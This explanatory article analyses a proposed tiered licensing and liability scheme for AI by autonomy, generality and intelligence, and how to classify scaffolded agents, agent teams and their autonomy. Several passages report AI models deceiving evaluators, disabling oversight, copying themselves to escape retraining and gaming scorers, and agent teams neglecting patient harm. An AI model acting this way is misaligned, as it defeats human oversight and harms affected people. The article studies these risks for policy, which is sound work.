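# Tiered licensing and liability for AI by autonomy, generality and intelligence

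## The proposal and the ideas behind it

*Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), a short paper from the Future of Life Institute, proposes licensing AI systems mainly by what they can do. The Institute is an independent nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. A government could also license systems by use, so that a program for sorting job applicants needs a licence and one for sorting photographs does not, or by the amount of computation behind them. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who directs the Institute, published a close variant of its proposal a month later in the essay *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025).

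Under both versions of the proposal, which is not law, a regulator would ask whether a system is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent. The number of these properties it has would determine how much the developer must show before training or releasing it, and a system with all three would face the strictest conditions. Above a certain amount of computation, the regulator would refuse permission regardless of how many of the properties the system has.

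### Training, running and permission

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. A computer feeds examples through the network, scores the output, shifts the numbers slightly in whichever direction improves the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the model, called inference, means giving the trained network a new input and computing its output, as happens whenever someone types a question into a chatbot.

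Training and inference both use computation, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers in a computer. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need roughly 400 million years to match it. Inference is usually measured by speed, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The original GPT-4 needed about 560 trillion FLOP for each token, a fragment of a word, and a system has to produce around seven tokens a second to keep up with human thought, which would take roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A system can have low training compute and a very high inference speed, as when a small model runs on a warehouse full of chips.

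A licence is official permission to do something on stated conditions, and the scheme sets separate conditions for training an AI system and for deploying it (putting it into use). In Aguirre's version, the regulator would grant licences on the basis of audits and safety cases. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already write them, with figures such as the expected time between failures. The burden of proof is politically important, because the developer has to show that a system isn't dangerous, rather than the regulator having to show that it is. A developer who cannot say how a system will behave therefore cannot make a safety case.

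### Three properties and a count

The Future of Life Institute defines each property. A system is strong in autonomy if it can perform many-step tasks, or take complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight or intervention. Self-driving cars meet this definition, but image classifiers don't. A system is strong in generality if it has a wide scope of application, can perform tasks for which nobody deliberately and specifically trained it, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 meets this definition, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold doesn't because it only predicts the shapes of proteins.

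Under the proposal, a system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts on the tasks it does best. A general model must match them across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold therefore counts as highly intelligent for a single skill, while a chatbot with one brilliant skill and many mediocre ones does not. This definition is quite different from the everyday meaning of intelligence, and readers who rely on the everyday meaning will put systems in the wrong tiers.

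Aguirre's wording of the autonomy test, unlike the Institute's, also covers a system that someone could *easily make* able to act on its own. This difference could matter a lot because many models only answer questions until a programmer adds a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and the ability to act in a loop. Such a model seems to count as weak in autonomy under the Institute's wording until someone adds a scaffold, but under Aguirre's it may count as strong from the day of its release.

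The Institute grants that systems have these properties in different measures. The count turns each measure into a yes or a no, and neither document gives a number at which the answer flips. The answers then produce a risk tier:

| Risk tier | Trigger |
|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of the three |
| RT-2 | Strong in two of the three |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three |
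| RT-4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s in inference |

The conditions rise with the tier, from none at RT-0 to something close to proof of safety at RT-3. RT-4 systems are prohibited, and only an international agreement could lift the ban. RT-4 is defined by the computation behind a system, so a system weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence could in principle fall into it, while one strong in all three could remain in RT-3 if it stayed below the computation limits.

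The Institute models this arrangement on the five-tier American classification of drugs and the AI Safety Levels in the AI company Anthropic's own safety policy. It defends grading by arguing that nobody would want nuclear reactors and sandwiches in the same testing category. A single rule for all systems would either burden thousands of harmless narrow programs or be too lenient to stop the systems that worry the Institute most.

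The Institute uses the term Tool AI for any AI that people can control with a degree of assurance that matches its risk tier. Tool AI is not itself a tier, so an RT-3 system with the required proof of controllability would qualify, while an RT-1 system whose developer had skipped the audit would not.

### Why the combination

The Future of Life Institute's argument starts from the possibility that AI could replace people. Humans are currently the only things on Earth strong in all three of autonomy, generality and intelligence, which is why they can do whole jobs and run whole institutions. A machine that lacks one of these properties can take over parts of what a person does, but one with all three could replace the person. It could also surpass any individual human, because its owners could copy it, speed it up and extend its memory, and it might find ways to improve itself.

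The rest of Aguirre's argument is about control. Generality makes a system harder to predict. A chess program may play moves that no human could foresee, but it only plays chess. With a general model, even the range of things it can do is uncertain, and GPT-4 developed abilities its trainers had neither intended nor predicted. Autonomy removes the person who would decide whether to act on a system's answer. Intelligence makes a system hard to supervise, even for someone who is trying. Aguirre compares the supervisor to a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster, and who can still give orders but cannot follow what happens next. A capable agent with almost any goal also has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help it achieve the goal.

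An AI system is easier to control if it lacks any one of autonomy, generality or intelligence. A general and autonomous assistant of limited ability makes mistakes that its user can catch. A self-driving car acts alone and drives well, but it only drives, so testers know what to test and existing vehicle rules apply. An expert system that only answers questions leaves the decision to the person who asked.

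The point about replacement is nearly true by definition, because a system that matches experts across a broad range of tasks without supervision can do most of what experts are paid for, at least in desk jobs. The point about control depends on how systems behave, and Aguirre's evidence for it fits the tiers a little awkwardly. The essay cites tests in which the models of the time deceived their evaluators, tried to disable oversight, and copied themselves elsewhere to escape retraining, but it also describes those models as relatively passive. If both descriptions are right, control problems start before a system has all three properties. That supports having serious rules at RT-2 and makes it less certain that a system missing one property will be easy to control.

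Aguirre also concedes that the properties are hard to separate. Pushing very hard on one tends to raise the others, and it may be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. This is probably the admission that most weakens the scheme as a way to classify systems, because it casts doubt on the class (general, expert and passive) that chatbot developers would most like their systems to be in.

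The argument gives good reasons to put systems with all three properties in the top tier and systems with none in the bottom tier. But tiering by the number of properties also assumes that any two are as dangerous as any other two, and the argument supports this much less well. Aguirre accepts at least one exception, an expert virology system, which should probably be in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

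### Why not simply define AGI

Aguirre objects to the obvious alternative of writing a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into law and requiring a licence for anything that meets it. The term usually means a system that can match human performance on most intellectual tasks, but Aguirre points out that people who use it cannot agree on whether AGI is decades away or already here, and argues that a legal trigger cannot work if experts disagree about whether it has been met. Companies also have their own definitions. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while leaked documents reportedly show that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it by $100 billion in profits.

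Aguirre sees two real difficulties behind the dispute over terminology. The first is that people differ so much in their ability at any given kind of mental work that there is no single human level to reach. The second is that ability has many dimensions, so a machine can be far better than people at arithmetic or recall and well below them elsewhere. Splitting the concept into parts helps with the second difficulty, because a regulator can record that a system is general but weak, or expert but narrow, without deciding whether it "is AGI". The Institute suggests reading the initials as "autonomous general intelligence", so that the name lists the properties.

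The split does less to resolve the first difficulty. Strong intelligence still means matching human experts, and someone has to decide which experts and on which tasks, so part of the old argument over "human level" remains in one of the three questions. The argument is smaller there, and a wrong answer moves a system by one tier instead of deciding whether any rule applies at all. I think this graduation is the better reason to prefer the count, because a law triggered only by AGI would place no requirements on a system that falls just short.

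A tier scheme also lets the proposal treat AGI differently from superintelligence, meaning AI that goes well beyond the best human experts. Aguirre separates developments that governments must prohibit from developments they must manage. A prohibition needs a clear line that inspectors can verify, and computation offers one because chips are scarce, expensive and countable. Management can tolerate grey areas as long as competent institutions handle them. The proposal therefore sets a numerical limit on computation at RT-4 and relies on judgement in the tiers below it.

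### From a computation limit to a count

Counting how many of the three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) a system has was a late addition to the proposal. Aguirre published the first version of the essay in November 2023, and the early versions relied on computation limits. They targeted "superhuman general-purpose AI", mainly by capping training computation at 10²⁵ FLOP. The United States would register large training runs and require makers of AI chips to build in controls that would let a remote custodian grant or refuse permission for blocks of computation. An agreement among the United States, China and other chip-making countries would then extend the system under a new United Nations agency. The plan also allowed for safety standards below the cap, which a computation threshold would trigger.

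Aguirre listed the weaknesses of this approach at the time. The essay used an estimate that hardware gets about 30 per cent cheaper each year for the same performance, so a fixed limit would catch ever smaller clusters. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed. In image recognition, the computation needed to reach a given result had fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year, and if the same held for general models, a limit would not stay useful for long. Aguirre wrote that governments would then need a more detailed regime based on risk or capability.

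The Institute's February 2025 paper set out tiers, and the essay's March 2025 version adopted nearly the same ones. By then the training ceiling had risen a hundredfold, to 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre now described a computation limit as a blunt tool that, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to stop AGI powerful enough to disrupt a society. The two changes make sense together, since a high ceiling could guard against superintelligence while the tiers dealt with systems below it. Aguirre notes in the essay that it gives his own opinions and not the Institute's official position, though he calls the two compatible.

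The full plan in *Keep the Future Human* has four parts, and the tiers are only one of them:

- Compute accounting: a standards body would fix how to count the computation behind a model, and developers of large models would report their totals to a regulator.
- Compute caps: governments would set legal maximums on training compute and inference rate, with controls in the chips to help enforce them.
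- Enhanced liability: developers of systems strong in all three properties would answer for harm without anyone having to prove carelessness, unless they had earned an exemption.
- Tiered safety and security standards: the licences and the conditions attached to RT-0 through RT-3.

The four parts depend on one another. Caps are unenforceable without an agreed way of counting computation, and the developer of a small model could use the same figures to claim exemption from the heavier liability. Liability is included largely because legislators could clarify it at once, without waiting for detailed technical standards, whereas the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. Once licensing exists, developers could earn the exemption by complying with it. The four parts are meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and Aguirre leaves most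 other harms to other laws.

### What the Institute has asked for since

Since the spring of 2025, the Future of Life Institute's public campaigns have mostly called for a single limit on AI instead of tiers. In October 2025 it released a one-sentence statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon among the signatories, and the Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the day of release. The statement contains no tiers, because a single sentence that had to suit all of these people could not include them.

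*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Institute issued from New Orleans in January, is longer and closer to a programme. It repeats the prohibition with the same two conditions, and would also forbid designs that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. It partly resembles the 2025 scheme. "Highly autonomous" systems would need review before development, but only where their controllability is not obvious, and the test does not consider generality or intelligence. Developers would be liable for defects, for misrepresenting what their systems can do, and for inadequate safety controls, which is narrower than liability for all harm regardless of care. The declaration does not count a system's properties or cap computation.

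The requests of late 2026 are more specific about what to restrict and when. In September, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls from world leaders at the United Nations for pacing and coordination, and asked for practical solutions, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. Four days later, the Institute's director of policy, Mark Brakel (2026), singled out the use of AI to build better AI in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. On 4 December the Institute published the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent safety testing before the use or deployment of systems that could enable cyberattacks, help build chemical or biological weapons or evade human control, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

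Judging by its publications, the Institute has not dropped the tiers. The standards paper was still on its website in July 2026, and in August the essay's site still listed tiered standards among its four measures. But the later campaign documents do not develop the tiers, so a regulator applying the scheme would have to work from the definitions and table of early 2025.

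## Deciding what counts as one system

Before regulators can ask whether a system is autonomous, general or intelligent, they have to decide what counts as the system. It could be the trained model alone, the model with its scaffold, the finished product with its interface and permissions, or a team of agents working on one job. An agent here is a model running inside a scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of ways to run models on medical tasks, formally defines an agent as a model paired with a "harness", another word for a scaffold.

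The European Union's AI Act mostly sorts AI systems by the purpose their provider states in instructions, sales material and technical documents, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown. A tier scheme based on ability cannot rely on the provider's stated purpose, so deciding what counts as one system matters much more.

### One model, with and without a scaffold

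Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, can be used in a chat window without tools. There it answers a person's question and then does nothing until the person types again. The person decides what to do with the answer, so this looks like a system weak in autonomy.

Now suppose a programmer puts the same model in a scaffold, which gives it a task and a list of tools, such as one that runs commands on a computer. When the model's output contains a command, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the text the model sees, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model stops calling tools or the scaffold reaches a limit. The model itself has not changed, but it can now work through a long task while its user is away.

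The scaffold also affects how well the model works. Researchers at Princeton run a leaderboard that includes CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Opus 4.5 scored 33 per cent with a general-purpose scaffold and 42 per cent with the team's own CORE-Agent, according to the leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. It scored 78 per cent with Anthropic's programming scaffold, according to the page *Claude Code*. An outsider, Nicholas Carlini, obtained the higher result and contacted the team within days of its first announcement. The team checked the result, corrected some grading errors and declared the benchmark solved, as it recounts in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. A regulator who had tested the model with only the first two scaffolds would have recorded that it failed most of the tasks.

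The gap is often smaller. On SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent with a standardised scaffold and 55.4 per cent with Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). A regulator cannot simply adopt the best scaffold as a reference, because in the experiments in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), no scaffold led consistently, and the same change of scaffold could help one model and hurt another. The paper also cites a case in which one scaffold scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4 per cent with a full one. A low score may therefore reflect how the tester connected the scaffold to the test.

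### What "easily" adds

The Future of Life Institute asks what a system "is able to perform" on its own, and *Keep the Future Human* adds "or can easily be made to perform". The addition covers models that developers sell for others to build on, since customers will supply the scaffold. It also covers products limited only by settings, such as a prompt that asks the user to approve each action.

The clause can move a system to a much higher tier. The Institute put OpenAI's o3 in RT-2 because it was general and expert but not autonomous. If an ordinary scaffold turned such a model into a competent agent, Aguirre's wording would put the model in RT-3 on the day of its release.

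Aguirre lists GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy, even though putting it in a loop takes little code. The most natural explanation is that "perform" means carrying out long tasks with some success, which GPT-4 in a loop mostly failed to do. On that reading, the tester has to show that the modified system works, not just that a scaffold exists.

Neither document explains how to decide what is easy. The essay's section on liability uses a slightly different test, under which a "passive" system must stay very limited in its ability to act "even under modest modification". The two tests can give different results, since downloading a large, ready-made scaffold is easy but not obviously a modest modification.

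A workable test would probably limit the tester's effort. For example, a competent programmer might get two weeks, any publicly available scaffold and a small allowance for training the model further. If the developer has a better scaffold in-house, the tester should use that too, since the developer could easily switch to it. Months of retraining on thousands of chips would exceed the limit. The exact figures are arbitrary, but a regulator could publish them in advance, and a developer could run the same test before applying.

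The tester should try several scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree across scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, and the paper recommends using several scaffolds to judge the model itself. For a licence, the best result matters more than the average, because the clause concerns what somebody could make the model do. A classification also needs an expiry date, since better scaffolds will appear while the model stays the same.

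### Guardrails that users can remove

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* says an assessor should assume that people will remove any removable guardrail from a widely available model, such as training to refuse long autonomous tasks. Even closed models, which stay on the developer's own computers, should count as likely to spread unless there is very high assurance that they will stay secure. Similarly, under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), safety measures do not exempt the most capable general-purpose models from the strictest class, although they do help a provider meet the duties of that class.

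This rule affects how an assessor would treat Aguirre's two suggestions for keeping a very capable system passive, which are to train "myopic" systems with a limited ability to plan and to build "oracles" that avoid answering questions about what to do. A missing ability is hard for a user to restore, so the myopic system could reasonably count as weak in autonomy. The oracle's avoidance looks more like a guardrail, and the assessor would have to ignore it if the developer released the model for anyone to modify.

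### Systems made of weaker parts

Aguirre also wants to allow powerful systems that engineers assemble from limited parts, an idea that the researcher Eric Drexler and others developed earlier. The parts would include AI models and ordinary software, and people could monitor and understand how they work together. No single part would come close to AGI, but the whole system would be both highly general and highly capable, and it would remain under strict human control.

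Suppose a company connects a broad but mediocre language model, which interprets requests, to fifty narrow programs that each match experts at one task. Every part is strong in one property and belongs in RT-1. The combined system can handle a wide range of requests at expert level, so it is general and intelligent, which makes it RT-2 as long as a person decides what to do with each result. If the company then lets the language model choose the programs and act on their results by itself, the system becomes RT-3. An inspector who classified only the parts would miss both changes, because every part is still in RT-1.

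A combined system therefore needs its own classification whenever its parts work together on a task under one operator's control. A human supervisor affects only its autonomy classification, and only if the supervisor can follow what passes between the parts. Aguirre accepts that AI systems might communicate more efficiently in forms people cannot read, but gives priority to human understanding. Someone who approves messages without understanding them provides little oversight. Two companies' systems that only trade with each other should usually be classified separately, because no single operator could be responsible for both.

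### Teams of agents

A team made from copies of one model may need its own assessment. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents on 12 tasks in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software company. The teams met business goals better but followed the ethical rules in their models' specifications less well.

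Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In their main experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had it. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. No program could meet both goals, because catching 95 per cent of cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average to at least $1,445. The finished program therefore shows how the agents weighed missed cases against cost.

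In one arrangement, a single agent wrote everything. In the other, a project manager agent split the work into eight modules and gave each to a coder agent, and the coders could not message one another. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to write a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. No one could have predicted a team's result on one task from how the model behaved alone, or even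 from how the team behaved on the other task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the assembled program, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview agents did all three less often in teams, where they tended to stay within their own modules. Across the models, the single agent led by an average of 24 points, which fell to 4 once the analysis allowed for these behaviours. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7, so there are probably other causes.

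Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one coder who was allowed to change any module. It brought teams back to roughly the single agent's level on the sepsis task, but Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short on the news task. The study covers only Claude models, and its software tasks force safety and business goals into conflict, so gaps may be smaller in ordinary work.

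These results concern safety, and a less safe team does not necessarily belong in a higher tier. But a safety case for one agent cannot simply carry over to a team of its copies. The team needs its own tests, with the work divided as it will be in use. Teams can also be more effective, so a team might match human experts on tasks where a single agent falls short.

### When a modified model becomes a new one

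Companies adapt one another's models, so a regulator needs to know when an adapted model must be classified again. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats a company that modifies another's model as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough indicator, it asks whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. For GPT-4, which was trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would be roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

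If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, it uses one third of a legal threshold instead. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP for the most capable class of models and 10²³ FLOP for the rest. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to updating the higher threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Under the guidelines, the original developer's later work never counts as a new model, because the Commission treats all development after the first large training run as part of the same model.

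The one-third rule exempts most adaptation because the Commission wants small companies to be able to build on existing models. It accepts that few modifications currently meet the threshold. The Commission also notes in its *General FAQ* that the guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement.

The fraction would be a poor trigger for the tiers, because adding a scaffold uses no training compute yet can turn a passive model into an autonomous one, and removing guardrails may use very little. The Commission's underlying question, whether the change is significant, fits much better. Anyone whose change could turn a weak property into a strong one, including the original developer, should have to apply for a new classification. Computation would need separate treatment, since Aguirre would add each round of training to the model's total.

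### The choices in order

A regulator could take the decisions in this order:

1. Find out whether outsiders can build on the model, through a programming interface or by downloading it. If they can, classify the model with the best scaffold that passes the test of ease, and ignore any guardrail that users could remove.
2. If the developer offers only a closed product, classify the product as sold, provided the developer can show that users cannot extend it and that thieves are very unlikely to obtain the model.
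3. If several parts or agents work together under one operator, classify the whole as well, and test it in the arrangement that the operator will use.
4. Repeat the classification when someone makes a change that could make a weak property strong, and when the expiry date arrives.

Where it is unclear what counts as one system, the default should be the model with its best readily available scaffold. An overly lenient classification is hard to undo, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

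There are serious objections to this default. Aguirre's scheme is supposed to reward companies for building passive systems, but if every capable general model counts as autonomous because a scaffold exists somewhere, a company gains little by leaving the tools out, and the category of general, expert and passive systems could be nearly empty. The default also makes a developer responsible for what others might build, whereas the EU gives separate duties to the company that makes a model and the company that builds a system on it. The exception for closed products preserves some of the reward, but it favours large companies that can afford strong security over those that release their models openly.

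## Judging whether a system is highly autonomous

Even after a regulator has settled on a model and a scaffold, "autonomous" can mean either that the system is able to finish long or consequential work without help or that its operator lets it work without asking for approval. A programmer who requires an agent to request approval for every command reduces its autonomy only in the second sense.

The scheme mainly needs a measure of ability, because the Institute's definition concerns what a system can do and regulators have to decide on a licence before most users have chosen any settings. Users can also change settings in seconds, whereas ability changes only with a new scaffold or more training. What a system is permitted to do matters most for closed products, where customers may be unable to turn off an agent's pauses for approval.

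### Measuring what a system can do

The best-known measure of ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Time horizon* is its name for the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a chosen success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks and 12 models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, which has five steps:

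1. Collect self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Pay skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times is the task's length. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
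3. Choose a scaffold for the model on a small practice set, then run the model six times on each task in a separate test set.
4. Search the runs for cheating, such as tricking the scoring program, and correct the scores.
5. Fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and find where it crosses 50 or 80 per cent.

The curve predicts that a system will complete a task that takes a person time *t* with probability 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures from METR's report collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two horizons give a *k* of about 0.8, so the curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete about two thirds of one-hour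 tasks and about a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than always being 50%. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore fix some failures but not most of them.

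METR also warns that its tasks differ from real work. The people it times are new to each task, like freelance contractors, so a professional who knows the project would be quicker. Real jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Horizons in other fields may differ by several orders of magnitude. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short.

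A time horizon also does not cover all of the Institute's definition, which includes complex actions in the real world, such as driving. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same logic, a car that makes a long series of short driving decisions might have a very short horizon, even with nobody at the wheel. A regulator using only the horizon could rate such a car as having low autonomy. Systems that act directly on the world need a separate test of whether they take consequential actions when nobody is in a position to stop them.

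### The figures for 2026, and how far to trust them

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about five hours when METR measured it in December 2025. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low.

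The interval is so wide because the test has few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. None took more than 30 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Other choices in the method also affect the estimates. In a March note, METR (2026) estimates that reasonable alternatives to its curve would lower recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and could double the 80 per cent ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the times humans take on tasks, which METR treats as exactly known. If those times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of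 2.3 in either direction. Allowing for people who tried a task and failed would raise horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The estimated speed of improvement changed much less, with the doubling time shifting by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

That is awkward for a regulator, because a tier depends on where one model stands, not on how fast models improve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. A small gain in ability could therefore carry a model from three minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to five hours took a much larger one. A legal threshold anywhere between two and 30 minutes would also separate models of nearly equal ability.

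*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) argues that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's latest update, published on 20 November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Performance on tasks that a computer can check kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, although they rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", where models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

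In the definition, "many-step tasks" could mean long programming tasks with a checkable result, which the leading models are now clearly strong at. It could also mean work in which the system has to decide what is worth doing, and there is much less evidence that the models are strong at that.

### What agents do in use

Usage records show how much of this ability people rely on. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions in Claude Code and through the interface that other companies use to build on its models. A turn in Claude Code was measured from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell slightly.

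The growth was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic infers that users handed over more work as they came to trust the tool, and that the models could already do more than users allowed. The inference is reasonable, but the contrast with a five-hour horizon exaggerates the gap, because an agent that works four times as fast as a person does three hours of human work in 45 minutes.

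How often people step in is harder to interpret. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for beginners, because they had switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. A regulator that counted approvals would therefore judge their agents to be less closely supervised than one that counted interruptions.

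Of the actions taken through Anthropic's interface for other companies, 87 per cent of the simplest had some human involvement, compared with only 67 per cent of the most complex, perhaps because approving hundreds of steps is impractical. Anthropic used its own models to classify the actions, and it can't see whether a customer reviews the work later. The data also end in early 2026, which is a long time ago for this subject.

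OpenAI has newer figures on its own researchers. It had an AI classifier estimate how long each task handed to an agent would have taken a person, and whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, found that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that between March and October the rate of success without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so better models may not explain all of the rise.

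These results are far below the benchmark's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the two at 80 per cent success. Using an index of other benchmark scores, Naam estimates the best model's METR horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies that the internal figure is about 12 minutes. Naam concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work.

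The gap is real, but its size is uncertain. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation into a range that METR itself calls unreliable. Researchers also give agents vague requests and some impossible ones, which lowers the success rate at every task length. The benchmark is still the better starting point for a licence because a regulator can repeat it before release, whereas only the developer holds the logs. The logs are better evidence of whether a system could replace a worker, which is the Institute's main concern, so a regulator should ask for them when a licence is due for renewal.

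### Scales based on the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), define autonomy by what is left for the user to do. Their five levels name the user's role:

- Operator: the user directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- Collaborator: the two plan and work together, and either can take over.
- Consultant: the agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge or preferences.
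- Approver: the agent turns to the user only for consent, for example before a risky step.
- Observer: the agent works alone, and the user can watch and stop it.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, which makes the user an approver. If the user turns approvals off, they become an observer, though the model is the same. Feng and colleagues treat the autonomy level as a design decision separate from capability, so their scale measures what the agent is permitted to do on its own. The scale suits closed products, where a regulator could reasonably treat the top two levels as strong autonomy if the agent is also capable enough to use that permission.

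They also sketch a test that connects permission with ability by finding the least user involvement at which an agent still reaches a set success rate. OpenAI's intervention figures come close to measuring this. An agent that completes half of its eight-hour tasks with one correction each is more autonomous than one that needs twenty, although both would fail a test that allowed no help.

The scale is harder to apply when one person runs many agents, because someone who approves every risky step of one agent may only glance at the requests of ten. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a guide for programmers, puts the number of agents on a separate axis, which runs from a single agent to a coordinating program that works continuously through a queue and calls a person only when something fails. By October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at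 once.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes an agent by four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is the agent's power to affect its surroundings, which is much greater for software that controls machinery than for a program confined to a simulation. Goal complexity is how elaborate the agent's goals can be. Each property has several grades, and an agent's grades on all four form its profile.

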